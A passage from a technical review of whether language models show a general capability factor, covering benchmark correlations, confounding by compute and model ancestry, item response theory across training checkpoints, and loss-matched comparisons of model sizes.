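| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | factor analysis | 72% of the shared variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | principal components | 90% |
| Sha and Zhao | 4,576 | 6 | principal components | 76% |

The percentages are only roughly comparable. Principal components include all the variation in scores, even variation specific to one test, and the share each component explains depends on the number of tests. If every pair of *k* tests correlates at *r*, the first component explains (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the variance. At a correlation of 0.64, that is 71% for five tests and 66% for nineteen.

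The choice of tests probably matters more. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave a small group of models the picture version of Raven's matrices, a reasoning test in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes. Their scores were almost unrelated to their averages on standard benchmarks (0.09). A benchmark set with more tests like this would produce a weaker general factor.

### How compute alone could produce the factor

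Suppose that reading and arithmetic depend on entirely separate parts of every model, and that neither helps the other. Developers still train some models with thousands of times more compute, meaning more arithmetic operations, than others. If both parts improve with compute, a model's score on task A is

*x*(A) = *a* + *b* log *C* + *e*

where *C* is the training compute, *b* is the gain on this task per unit of log compute, and *e* is whatever is peculiar to this model on this task. Task B has its own *a*, *b* and *e*. If the *e* terms of different tasks are unrelated, the only thing the two scores share is log *C*, and

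*r*(A, B) = *r*(A, log *C*) × *r*(B, log *C*)

A single factor would produce this same pattern, so factor analysis would find a perfect general factor, and each task's loading would be its correlation with log compute. If every task correlates with log compute at 0.8, all pairs of tasks correlate at 0.64 and the factor accounts for 64% of the variance. This is very close to what Ilić and Gignac found, even though the models in this example are assumed to have no general ability.

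Data and release date can have the same effect. A team that filters its training text well may gain on many benchmarks at once. A model from 2025 benefits from newer methods and larger budgets than one from 2023. Krakauer points out that developers also optimise for the benchmarks they know. In all these cases, the common cause is a decision or a budget outside the model. The factor would still be real, but as a property of the population, which is how Borsboom and his co-authors described intelligence.

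Compute certainly does some of this work. Ruan and colleagues estimated it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. They then described each family by a straight line,

capability = *θ* log *C* + *ν*

where the slope *θ* and the starting level *ν* belong to the family. Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, but within each one the first component followed its line closely, with an *R*² above 0.9 (1 would be a perfect fit). This is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the families average fewer than four models each. Three models with scores of 20, 30 and 50 at evenly spaced levels of log compute give an *R*² of 0.96, even though the second gain is twice the first.

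### What remains after removing size and date

If log compute fully explained the correlation between scores on two tasks, the scores would be uncorrelated among models with equal compute. Researchers can estimate the correlation at equal compute with a partial correlation. They predict each score from log compute, then correlate the prediction errors.

Kearns controlled for parameter count, using scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models. The 19 tasks range from detecting sarcasm to keeping track of shuffled objects. Size accounted for between 12% and 52% of the variation in scores on a task. Removing its effect lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48 and reduced the variance along the strongest single dimension by a fifth. Most of the general factor therefore remains after controlling for size.

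But parameter count is a poor proxy for compute. Training OLMo 2 7B took more than 13 times as much compute as training Pythia's 6.9B model, though the two are almost the same size. Scores adjusted for size still reflect this difference, along with differences in data and method. Compute could therefore still account for much of the remaining 0.48.

Kearns goes further and calls the general factor illusory, a proxy for model size, but the evidence for this is weaker. An ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores gave one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance, while Kearns's "structured capabilities" model gave three sizeable factors with 41%, 36% and 14%. Unlike the ordinary analysis, this model lets size influence the capabilities, and it first converts the scores to a scale that stretches differences near the guessing level and near a perfect score. Kearns also fitted a version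 with the conversion but without size, and its factors took 41%, 37% and 14%. The conversion therefore broke up the dominant factor, and adding size changed almost nothing. The new factors may also correlate with one another, so there could still be a general dimension behind them.

Krakauer controlled for release date in data on 39 models from 2019 to 2025, though only 19 of them have scores on all five main benchmarks. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. After Krakauer subtracted a linear trend over time, the first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive. The improvement of models over time again explains only part of why the scores are correlated.

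The first component seems to weaken over time in Krakauer's results, but this needs more caution. Its share of the variance fell from 92% for eight models from the year to March 2024 to 64% for four models from after September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering appeared. The standardised scores of four models can vary in at most three dimensions, so even random numbers would give the first component at least a third of the variance, and usually much more. When Krakauer instead added models one by one to a growing pool, using the same four benchmarks, the first component's share stayed above 90%.

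Krakauer also reports that most benchmarks correlate negatively once the first component is removed, at −0.24 on average, and interprets this as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. But that average follows almost entirely from how the remainders are calculated. The first component is nearly a plain average of the five benchmarks, so each model's remainders must sum to about zero, and five quantities with similar spread that always sum to zero have an average correlation of about −0.25. Only departures from that average are informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions remain positively correlated (0.59), as do school arithmetic and coding (0.53).

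Comparing finished models can't show whether researchers should control for size, because the same table of scores could arise in two ways. Size might raise many unrelated skills, in which case it is a nuisance variable and researchers should control for it. Or it might raise one general capability that in turn raises every score, in which case controlling for size discards part of what they want to measure.

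### The smaller components depend on which models are in the sample

Sha and Zhao tested whether the same components appear in different sets of models. They used results from 153 models on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, and repeatedly split the models at random into two halves. The first component was similar in both halves (agreement of 0.86) and the second fairly similar (0.69). From the third onward, agreement fell below 0.5, although eight components were larger than chance would produce. A component can therefore be statistically significant in one collection of models and not reappear in another. The second component separates models specialised in code from general-purpose models, so it describes a choice that developers make about training.

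Even the sign of a correlation can depend on which models are compared. In a selection of 188 mostly well-known models, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64 between MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, which tests reasoning over long stories. Among all 4,576 models on the same leaderboard, it was about +0.5. Their figures do not really support their explanation, a Simpson's paradox driven by model size, because with size held constant the correlation is still −0.63 in the selection and +0.32 in the full population. Some other difference between the selection and the full population must matter, and Sha and Zhao suggest training style. Someone who had seen only the 188 models might have concluded that mathematics and story reasoning compete for a model's capacity.

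### Models with common ancestors

All these calculations treat the models as independent cases, but few of them are independent. OpenAI and Cohere made 17 of the 29 models in Burnell's sample, and some of those are successive versions of the same product. The 4,576 leaderboard entries use only 64 distinct architectures. Many entries are fine-tuned copies, made by training an existing model a little further, or merges of several models.

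Suppose, as an invented example, that a leaderboard lists 500 fine-tuned copies of each of two base models. Copies of the first average 40 on both reading and arithmetic, and copies of the second average 60 on both. Among copies of the same model, the two scores vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 5. The variance of each score is then 100 between the groups and 25 within them, while the covariance is 100 between the groups and zero within them. The pooled correlation is 100/125, or 0.8. With 1,000 entries, the usual formula would give a 95% confidence interval of 0.78 to 0.82. Yet the correlation comes entirely from the difference between two base models, and a line can always be drawn through two points.

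Ilić and Gignac made the most direct attempt to account for related models in the sample. They started with 3,862 models, used a clustering algorithm to remove near-duplicates, and then dropped models that had the same parameter count and very similar names. Their results were much the same with 2,415, 1,599 or 591 models, so near-copies do not create the general factor. But two descendants of one base model both stay in the sample if their makers gave them different enough names. Models from rival companies are not fully independent either, because they train on overlapping web text, as Krakauer notes.

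Comparing models within one family removes most differences in ancestry. Sha and Zhao found that two broad benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, correlate at 0.97 among Qwen models alone, and Ruan's straight lines also hold within families. Shared descent is therefore unlikely to fully explain these relationships. But models in a family differ mainly in size and compute, so comparing them doesn't reduce the effect of compute. Separating the effects of ancestry and compute would require many models trained with equal compute by unrelated developers.

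### Prediction, and the case for a causal reading

It is possible to predict a new model's scores without knowing where the factor comes from, provided the new model resembles the old ones. A correlation produced by compute is as useful for this as any other. Ruan and colleagues used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, carrying out tasks in several steps. Kearns compared three methods by hiding one task at a time, fitting each method to the weakest 80% of models on that task, and predicting the scores of the rest. The average squared error was 3.56 using parameter count alone, 1.47 using principal components as Ruan's group had done, and 1.16 using the structured capabilities model. Other benchmark scores are much better predictors than size, but the difference between the last two methods was not statistically significant.

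Such predictions are least safe for the strongest models. Sha and Zhao measured the effective number of dimensions along which the six leaderboard scores vary, which is 1 when a single dimension accounts for all the variation. It was 2.65 among the weakest models, 1.40 in the upper middle and 2.52 among the strongest. A rule fitted to the upper middle would make the strongest models look more uniform than they are.

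The best argument for reading the general factor causally is that developers set how much compute a model gets. Models of different sizes in a family share most of their recipe, so comparing them is close to an experiment. The first component rose with compute across model families, including those trained mainly on code or on many languages. It is reasonable to conclude that, under a given recipe, more compute causes higher scores on most benchmarks together. Between-person data can't support as firm a causal claim about *g*, because nobody can set a person's general intelligence.

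But this claim is about what happens when a developer trains another model. The larger model comes from a separate training run and has more weights, and its final scores don't show which of its skills came first or whether one helped another develop. Compute might improve many separate skills, one shared capability that all the tests draw on, or skills that strengthen each other, as in the mutualism model. Any of these could produce the same correlations among finished models. Kearns, whose model treats size as a cause of capabilities, accordingly disclaims any causal inference and suggests intervening on the circuits inside models.

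Compute also accumulates within a single run, while the number of parameters stays fixed, so a positive correlation between capabilities over the whole run would fit any of these accounts. A more informative test would be whether a model that scores above its own trend in reading also scores above its trend in arithmetic at the same checkpoint.

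## Which capabilities rise and fall together within one run

To find out whether reading and arithmetic rise and fall together during a run, researchers need scores that are comparable across checkpoints. Plain accuracy is poorly suited to this because an early checkpoint scores near chance on questions hard enough to test the finished model, while the finished model gets nearly everything right on questions that suit the early checkpoint. A ten-point gain also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress, since going from 30% to 40% may take far less training than going from 85% to 95%.

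### Putting every checkpoint on one scale

Item response theory, which many standardised exams use, estimates the properties of each question (or "item") along with the ability of each test-taker. In its two-parameter form, the probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

*P*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ)))

Here *θ*ᵢ is the model's ability and *b*ⱼ is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination *a*ⱼ determines how steeply that chance rises with ability. When ability is one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 73% if *a*ⱼ is 1 and 88% if *a*ⱼ is 2.

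To calibrate the test, researchers collect answers from many test-takers and estimate all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together. They can then hold the difficulties and discriminations fixed and estimate the ability of a new test-taker, who need not answer the same questions as the others.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied this to training runs. They calibrated each of six benchmarks separately on 102 finished models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, leaving out fine-tuned copies and merges as well as relatives of the models they planned to test. They then scored 61 to 94 checkpoints from each of six runs: Amber, Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B, the first two generations of OLMo at 7B, and the 65B model K2.

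Fluid Benchmarking chooses each question based on the answers so far. It picks the question that gives the most information at the current ability estimate, where information is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), *a* is how sharply the question discriminates between ability levels, and *P* is the estimated probability of a correct answer. A question that the model would get right 98% of the time gives about a thirteenth as much information as an equally discriminating one it would get right half the time. Early checkpoints therefore get easier questions than later ones.

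Hofmann and colleagues measured validity by the difference between a model's ranks on two benchmarks that target the same capability, such as ARC Challenge and MMLU, with a smaller difference indicating better validity. They measured variance by adding up the sizes of all the rises and falls in a training curve and dividing by its net change. Lower variance is also better, and a curve that never reverses direction scores about 1.

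| | 10 questions | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance, accuracy on random questions | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Rank distance, ability from random questions | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Rank distance, Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Variation, accuracy on random questions | 29.0 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| Variation, ability from random questions | 18.2 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
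| Variation, Fluid Benchmarking | 10.7 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

With 50 or more questions, most of the gain in validity comes from the ability scale, and most of the gain in steadiness from adapting the questions. Adaptive selection also reduces the number of mislabelled questions, from an average of 0.75 in a random set of 100 MMLU questions to 0.01 in an adapted set.

The variation figures can be misleading because they divide by a run's net change on a benchmark, which is tiny when the run barely improves. With accuracy on 100 random questions, the figure is 49.7 for MMLU and only 3.8 for HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. The average is even worse for accuracy on the full benchmarks (23.8) than for accuracy on 500 random questions (10.2), probably because a few almost flat curves dominate it. But the improvement appears on all six benchmarks, so it doesn't depend on MMLU alone.

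Over the last 30% of the OLMo 2 7B run, accuracy on HellaSwag fluctuated around the same level while estimated ability kept rising. Someone who correlated accuracies to find which capabilities develop together would have concluded that this skill had stopped developing.

### Whether question difficulties carry over to checkpoints

Fluid Benchmarking relies on measurement invariance, meaning that a test relates to the capability it measures in the same way across the groups or times compared. It takes its estimates of question difficulty from finished models and assumes that they also hold for checkpoints. This assumption matters more for adaptive tests than for ordinary ones. Two checkpoints that answer the same 500 questions can be compared by how many they got right, but if one got easy questions and the other got hard ones, the comparison depends on how much harder the hard ones are for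 a model in training.

The better rank distances suggest that the assumption is not badly wrong, since difficulties that were meaningless for checkpoints would be unlikely to improve predictions about them. But they don't establish invariance, because a scale can be smooth and useful for prediction and still exaggerate progress at one stage of training.

*Position* (2025), which argues for tests designed specifically for AI, warns against assuming invariance even between finished models. Developers fine-tune them to different degrees and on different data, so one model may have a higher MMLU average because it does better on legal questions, while being much worse at chemistry. Hofmann and colleagues avoided part of this problem by calibrating only on models that had not been fine-tuned.

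Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) give another reason for doubt in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They set aside the 14 strongest of 70 models and tested whether the questions that separated the weaker models also separated the stronger ones. Often they did not, although the agreement was better when the models were split at random. This result doesn't necessarily mean that invariance fails. They measured discrimination as the correlation between success on a question and the overall score, which is zero for any question that every weak model fails. The two-parameter formula predicts this even with *a* and *b* unchanged.

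The formula has a clearer weakness early in training, because it does not account for guessing. A model that picks at random from four options answers 25% of questions correctly on average. If the questions have a discrimination of 1, that success rate corresponds to an ability of −1.1 when their difficulty is 0 and −4.1 when it is −3. The estimate therefore depends on which questions the method selects, even though the model is guessing in both cases. A three-parameter version of the formula adds a guessing rate for each question.

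The simplest direct test of invariance would be to calibrate the questions twice, once on finished models and once on checkpoints from many runs, and check whether their order of difficulty stays the same. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) makes this kind of comparison between translations of a benchmark, checking whether the questions keep their rank order in all languages at once.

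A stricter test looks for differential item functioning, which means that a question is easier for one group than for another at the same level of ability. The Mantel-Haenszel method sorts test-takers into bands by total score and compares the groups within each band. Suppose that in band *k*, *A* finished models answer the question correctly and *B* fail, while *C* checkpoints answer it correctly and *D* fail, with *N* test-takers altogether. The combined odds ratio is

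Σ(*A*ₖ*D*ₖ/*N*ₖ) / Σ(*B*ₖ*C*ₖ/*N*ₖ)

An odds ratio near 1 in every comparison would support invariance. If 12 of 20 finished models and 6 of 20 checkpoints got a question right, all with the same total score, the odds ratio would be 3.5, so the question would be much harder for checkpoints than their overall scores suggest. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) applies the method to different families of finished models, and it would also work with checkpoints as the second group.

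*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* avoids Mantel-Haenszel-type tests because they require groups of comparable ability. That requirement is hard to meet when comparing checkpoints with finished models, because very early checkpoints are weaker than almost any model on a leaderboard. Checkpoints from one run also share most of their history, so a proper test would have to treat runs, rather than checkpoints, as the independent cases.

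### When a score depends on the format of the test

Invariance can fail for a whole benchmark as well as for single questions. Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7B models for 210 billion tokens and tested them on MMLU in two formats. In the standard format, the prompt lists four lettered options and the model picks a letter. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the score depends on which answer text the model assigns the highest probability.

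By the end of training, the models averaged 25.9% in the standard format, about the level of guessing, and 37.5% in the cloze format. The order of the scores matched the order of the checkpoints much more closely in the cloze format (0.95, where 1 means an unbroken rise) than in the standard format (0.09). Yet across 70 models that Madaan and colleagues treat as fully trained, scores in the two formats correlate at 0.92.

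The two kinds of data therefore give different results even for the same set of questions. For the first 210 billion tokens, the cloze MMLU score rises while the standard score stays flat, so any correlation with the standard score would be almost entirely noise. In a 13B model trained for longer, the standard score jumped at around 800 billion tokens and was higher than the cloze score from then on. The standard format presumably requires an extra skill, linking the content of an answer to its letter. Most finished models have that skill, so comparing them gives little sign of it.

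Replacing right-or-wrong scoring with the probability of the chosen answer makes many training curves smoother. The same measure of agreement with training order rose from 0.56 to 0.90 on COPA, a test of cause and effect, and from 0.79 to 0.98 on HumanEval, a programming test. The change made little difference on standard MMLU (0.15), and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a similar change lowered the agreement from 0.74 to 0.30.

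The ranking of evaluation formats can also change during a run. *No Second Run* (SII and Xinxu AI, 2026) describes the training of a 30B model on 11.8 trillion tokens. Its developers scored HumanEval under several protocols, and the ranking of these protocols changed from checkpoint to checkpoint, so they recorded the highest score at each checkpoint. This is a reasonable estimate of the model's best performance, but it makes correlations harder to interpret because the curve may switch between protocols partway through.

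The same developers ranked 23 checkpoints by average score before and after a short round of fine-tuning. The rank correlation was 0.80 for 13 checkpoints from the first stage and 0.44 for ten later ones. The checkpoint at step 159,000 fell from first to third in its group after fine-tuning, while the one at step 210,000 rose from sixth to first. The two rankings use different benchmarks, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the disagreement. Some of the reordering is also probably noise, because the later ten checkpoints differ by only 1.2 points before fine-tuning and the developers fine-tuned each one only once per setting.

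### Why two rising scores almost always correlate

Scores on two tests can give a misleading correlation if both rise during training, even if they are measured perfectly. In this invented example, five evenly spaced checkpoints are scored on two tests.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 20 | 31 | 39 | 51 | 59 |
| Task B | 10 | 19 | 31 | 39 | 51 |
| Change in A | | 11 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
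| Change in B | | 9 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| A minus its trend | −0.4 | 0.8 | −1.0 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| B minus its trend | 0.4 | −0.8 | 1.0 | −1.2 | 0.6 |

The scores correlate at 0.99, but their changes from one checkpoint to the next correlate at −1. The sum of the two scores rises by exactly 20 points every time, so when A gains more than usual, B gains less than usual by the same amount. The scores correlate positively because both skills grow over the run, even though they vary in opposite directions around that growth. The raw scores of one run mix growth with fluctuation, just as pooled data on many people mix two sources of covariance. Growth is usually much larger than fluctuation.

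Across the 13 first-stage checkpoints in *No Second Run*, average scores before and after fine-tuning correlate at 0.87, but their changes from each checkpoint to the next correlate at about −0.34. Nearly all of the 0.87 seems to come from both averages rising over time. The negative correlation is not evidence of a trade-off, because with only 12 changes over uneven intervals, the true correlation could easily be zero.

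Two common ways to remove growth are detrending and differencing. Detrending fits a curve to each score over time and keeps the remainders, as in the last two rows of the table, where the curve is a straight line. Differencing uses the changes between checkpoints. Both give −1 in the example, but they can give different results on real data.

Detrending depends on choosing the right curve. If two skills improve quickly at first and slowly later, subtracting a straight line from each leaves two matching humps, which correlate even if the fluctuations around the true growth curves are unrelated. A very flexible curve may instead remove the shared ups and downs that the researcher wanted to study.

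Differencing avoids having to choose a curve but magnifies noise, because each change contains the errors of two scores. Suppose that the true changes in two skills match perfectly and have a standard deviation of half a point, while each score has a random error of one point. The variance of each observed change then includes 2 from the errors and only 0.25 from the true change, so the observed correlation would be about 0.11 instead of 1. Spacing checkpoints further apart helps, since true changes usually grow with the interval and the errors do not.

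Neither method makes successive checkpoints independent. A checkpoint inherits nearly all its weights from the one before, so a skill that is unusually strong at one is likely to be strong at the next. For two series in which neighbouring values correlate at *r*₁ and *r*₂, a common approximation puts the effective number of observations at

*n*(1 − *r*₁*r*₂)/(1 + *r*₁*r*₂)

If a run has 90 checkpoints and each score correlates at 0.9 between neighbouring checkpoints, a correlation between two scores is based on the equivalent of about nine independent observations. A correlation of 0.3 would be convincing with 90 independent observations but is weak evidence with nine. Two unrelated scores that drift at random can easily correlate at 0.5 or −0.5 over a run. Differencing, which replaces scores with the gains between checkpoints, also makes neighbouring values dependent, because a score that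 is high by chance makes the gain before it look too large and the gain after it too small.

*Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, handles these problems with unusual care. It calculates correlations within each run and then averages them over runs, which treats each run as one independent case. It repeats the analysis after removing linear, quadratic and logarithmic trends. To study changes, it compares each checkpoint with the one closest to a full pass through the data later, which allows enough time for real change to build up. Counting runs also avoids overstating certainty. If 90 out of 90 runs show a positive correlation, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such runs starts at 96%. Pretraining studies seldom have that many runs, and a study of a single large model has only one.

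### Sudden swings late in training

Wen and colleagues studied fluctuations so large that they don't need detrending. They ran six tests on checkpoints of Olmo 3 (7B and 32B) and Apertus (8B and 70B). In five of the tests, following a shallow pattern gives a different answer from doing the actual task.

| Test | Tempting answer | Correct answer | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped Answer | the usual label for a text | the reversed label that the examples use | 8 |
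| Repetitive Answer | the answer that all the examples share | the solution to the new problem | 4 |
| Successive Answer | the next item in the sequence of earlier answers | the solution to the new problem | 4 |
| Truthy Answer | what sounds true | what is true | 2 |
| Intuitive Answer | the first number that comes to mind | the solution to the puzzle | 3 |
| Multi-hop Persona QA | none defined | facts about a person whom the examples describe without naming | 6 |

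In one Successive Answer dataset, each prompt gives a series of arithmetic problems whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on, and ends with a problem such as 68 − 60. The model can either continue the sequence with the next number or calculate the answer, 8. Olmo 3 32B scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The score fell and recovered within 40 billion tokens, less than 1% of the model's training. Each score is an average over four random selections of examples, and with 494 questions, the sampling error of a score near 81% is under two points.

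In the persona tests, one ability held steady while a closely related one fluctuated. From 2 trillion tokens onward, the 32B model could identify Adolf Hitler from about 90 harmless facts, such as his dog's name, about 90% of the time. Its accuracy on questions that required one more step, such as naming his doctor, ranged between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. The 7B model's scores were often too low to fall much. It stayed near 0% on a letter-counting test throughout pretraining and mostly gave the intuitive but wrong answer to two of the three puzzles.

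Wen and colleagues call these switches mode-hopping and tested several less interesting explanations for them.

The same models were steady on ten ordinary datasets covering sentiment, topics, word problems and general knowledge, which counts against the first explanation, that scores at these checkpoints are generally unstable. For instance, the models classified the texts of the Flipped Answer test with 80% to 100% accuracy across pretraining when the usual labels were used. Poorly formatted answers can't explain the swings either, because all the tests except the persona one compare the probabilities of fixed answers.

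Accuracy might also have exaggerated small changes, because it counts each answer as simply right or wrong. The swings remained when Wen and colleagues instead used the probability of the correct answer minus that of the tempting one. This doesn't fully rule out exaggeration, because probabilities also change fastest in the middle of their range. If the log-odds between the two answers move from +2 to −2, the probability of the correct one falls from 0.88 to 0.12. When two strategies are closely matched, a moderate change inside the model can therefore cause a real reversal in its behaviour, and the size of that reversal doesn't show how much the model changed.

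They also considered whether the optimiser was bouncing around a good solution. In their one-step experiment, a single further training step had hardly changed the answers. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints along the oscillating curve, which should cancel such bouncing, reduced the swings but didn't remove them. These results are evidence against instability from step to step, but weaker evidence about slower drift, because thousands of steps separate the checkpoints at 2.17 and 2.19 trillion tokens.

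The models had also received plenty of training data, 9 to 90 times what the Chinchilla scaling law (a rule for dividing compute between model size and data) recommends for their sizes. All the checkpoints came from the main stage of pretraining, where the data was randomly shuffled, so no planned change in the data mixture coincided with the swings.

They propose that general and shallow circuits (groups of internal components that carry out a computation) compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training determines which kind prevails. Their continued-training experiment supports a role for the data, but the competition between circuits remains a conjecture because they measured only behaviour, not the circuits themselves.

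### Which of the swings coincide

A checkpoint that falls back on habit in one dataset does not necessarily do so in others. Wen and colleagues correlated scores across checkpoints for pairs of datasets within the same test. In the Flipped Answer test, the examples label positive reviews as negative, and the model must do the same. SST-2 and IMDB are both collections of film reviews, yet scores on their flipped versions correlate at only 0.43, so they share about 18% of their variance.

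In an earlier version of the study, Wen and colleagues reported correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 between different sentiment datasets and below 0.1 between sentiment and topic datasets. If the swings came from changes in a general tendency to follow the examples instead of habit, all of these scores would have risen and fallen together, so the cause seems to be much narrower.

Noise in the scores is unlikely to be the main reason that the ups and downs on film reviews don't show up in topic classification. Wen and colleagues had a language model write two paraphrased versions each of SST-2 and IMDB, and scores on versions of the same dataset correlated strongly. Psychologists check a test's reliability in the same way, using parallel forms. Wen and colleagues suggest that the tempting patterns matter. IMDB reviews are much longer than those in SST-2 and contain more words such as "happy" or "sad",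 which pull the model back towards the usual label.

Average correlations within a test were usually low, but higher in the larger models. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the tendency to generalise becomes more universal with size. That may well be right, but two simpler effects would also produce higher correlations in larger models. A small model that stays near 0% on a dataset has almost no variation there to correlate with its scores on other datasets. The published figures also appear to use raw scores, so if the larger model improves on several datasets over the run, that shared trend raises its correlations. Repeating the analysis on changes in score between checkpoints, using only datasets where both models are well away from 0% and 100%, would separate these explanations.

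Wen and colleagues could still find checkpoints that did well or badly on most of the suite. In Olmo 3 32B, the checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens scored consistently higher than the one at 4.9 trillion, and they used this pair in their post-training experiments. The pair is weak evidence of a common factor, because they selected it for its consistency. Even if five tests were unrelated, one checkpoint in 32 would score above the median on all five, so a search through a few hundred checkpoints would find several.

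Selection also affected their attempt to predict the swings from measures of a model's internal complexity. When they chose the best layer for each measure, average correlations with test performance ranged from 0.35 to 0.56, but a random measure given the same choice of layers reached 0.4.

The suite's narrowness limits all of these results. It has 27 datasets, but the questions within each dataset follow one pattern, so a single change of strategy can change hundreds of answers. The Intuitive Answer test consists of three well-known puzzles with 200 variants each, and each persona has five questions. Wen and colleagues also report correlations only within each test, so they do not show whether a checkpoint that reverts to habit in Flipped Answer also continues the sequence in Successive Answer, which would tell us more about a general factor.

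These swings are in the choice between two ways of answering, which is different from the capabilities that most benchmarks measure. The 32B model probably did not forget how to subtract and then relearn it within 40 billion tokens. The correlations of 0.43 and below 0.1 also cannot be compared with the averages of 0.56 to 0.73 found across finished models, because nobody has given these tests to a large sample of finished models.

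### One factor model for both kinds of data

A fair comparison would use the same tasks for both kinds of data. Researchers could take a few dozen runs and calculate two covariance matrices, one from the finished models and one from each checkpoint's deviation from its own run's growth curve. They would then fit a factor model with the same loadings to both and test whether letting the loadings differ improved the fit. No study seems to have done this, though a few come close, each leaving out a different part.

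The largest study, *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026), fitted item response models to 6,612 checkpoints from DataDecide, a suite of models in 14 sizes, from 4M to 1B parameters, trained on 25 data mixtures. Each run contributes 6 to 30 checkpoints, and every checkpoint answered 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. Truong and colleagues calibrated the questions on these checkpoints, so they did not have to assume that difficulties estimated on a separate set of finished models would also apply to them.

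Truong and colleagues estimated an ability for each benchmark and found that most pairs of abilities were highly correlated. The correlation between ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, two sets of school science questions, reached 0.99. The main exception was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions known to be noisy. These results are consistent with a strong general factor, but the pooled data mix differences between runs with growth within each run. They also found that ability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, at least for the final checkpoints used to fit the line. Compute alone could therefore produce these correlations, as it could among finished models, regardless of how abilities vary around the trend within each run.

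Their data could support the missing analysis, which would involve subtracting each run's average and growth curve and comparing what is left with the differences between finished models. The results would apply only to models of up to 1B parameters and to multiple-choice tests, and some runs have too few checkpoints for a reliable growth curve.

*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) puts the checkpoints of all Pythia sizes into a single principal component analysis. The models follow nearly the same path along the top components, and the differences between sizes appear in the lower, noisier ones. The analysis is based on how much the models' probabilities for text differ, so its components cannot be matched to reading, arithmetic or any other capability. A shared path would also be expected if general growth accounts for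 most of the variation among the pooled checkpoints.

The most direct evidence comes from Hofmann and colleagues. Before settling on a separate ability for each benchmark, they fitted a single ability to all six using finished models, then used it to track Amber through training. Amber's accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell during pretraining, but the single ability estimate rose. The estimate gave most weight to the TruthfulQA questions on which accuracy rose with general ability, so it hid the decline on the others. This is only one benchmark in one run, but it shows that an ability fitted to finished models can give the wrong direction of change during training.

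## Whether a half-trained large model resembles a finished small one

Every checkpoint and every finished model has a loss, so loss can serve as a common scale for comparing development with differences between models. Suppose that loss alone determines what a model can do. Its score on task *j* would then be

*s*ⱼ = *f*ⱼ(*L*)

where *L* is the loss and *f*ⱼ is a curve that differs between tasks but is the same for every model. A large model whose loss passes through 2.0 on its way down would have the same scores at that moment as a small model that finishes at 2.0. A small change in loss, Δ*L*, would change the score on task *j* by about *f*ⱼ′(*L*)Δ*L*, where *f*ⱼ′ is the slope of the curve. This would be true whether the change came from training a model further or from replacing it with a larger one. Over any short stretch of loss, differences between finished models would therefore follow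 the same pattern as changes within one run.

Researchers could also match models on tokens or compute. At equal tokens, the larger model usually has the lower loss and does better on most tasks. At equal compute, the larger model is still very early in its training. A 175B model can process only about 11 billion tokens with the compute a 6.7B model uses on 300 billion. Both comparisons help in deciding how to allocate a training budget. But only matching on loss removes the difference in overall progress, so any remaining difference is in the profile of scores. Psychologists do something similar when they match children on mental age instead of chronological age.

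### Sizes compared at equal loss

In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) compared 147 checkpoints from six sizes of Meta's OPT models, from 125M to 175B parameters, all trained on the same data. They matched checkpoints by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. On 74 multiple-choice tasks from the BIG-Bench collection, average accuracy at a given perplexity was about the same for every size. Larger models scored higher when trained on the same number of tokens, but with the same amount of compute, smaller models did better, except for the 125M model.

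Matching averages are weak evidence that two models score similarly on individual tasks. If a large model were 10 points better than a small one on 37 of the tasks and 10 points worse on the other 37, their averages would be identical. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may hide patterns in individual tasks. When they plotted 18 tasks separately, accuracy still lined up with perplexity across model sizes, though it fluctuated much more during training.

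In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reported separate results for 12 benchmarks, six in English and six in Chinese. They trained models of 1.5B, 6B and 32B parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, with the same data mixture, vocabulary and architecture, and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. These are the correlations between loss and score on the English benchmarks, with all three runs pooled.

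| Benchmark | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | −0.996 | −0.994 |
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | −0.996 | −0.994 |
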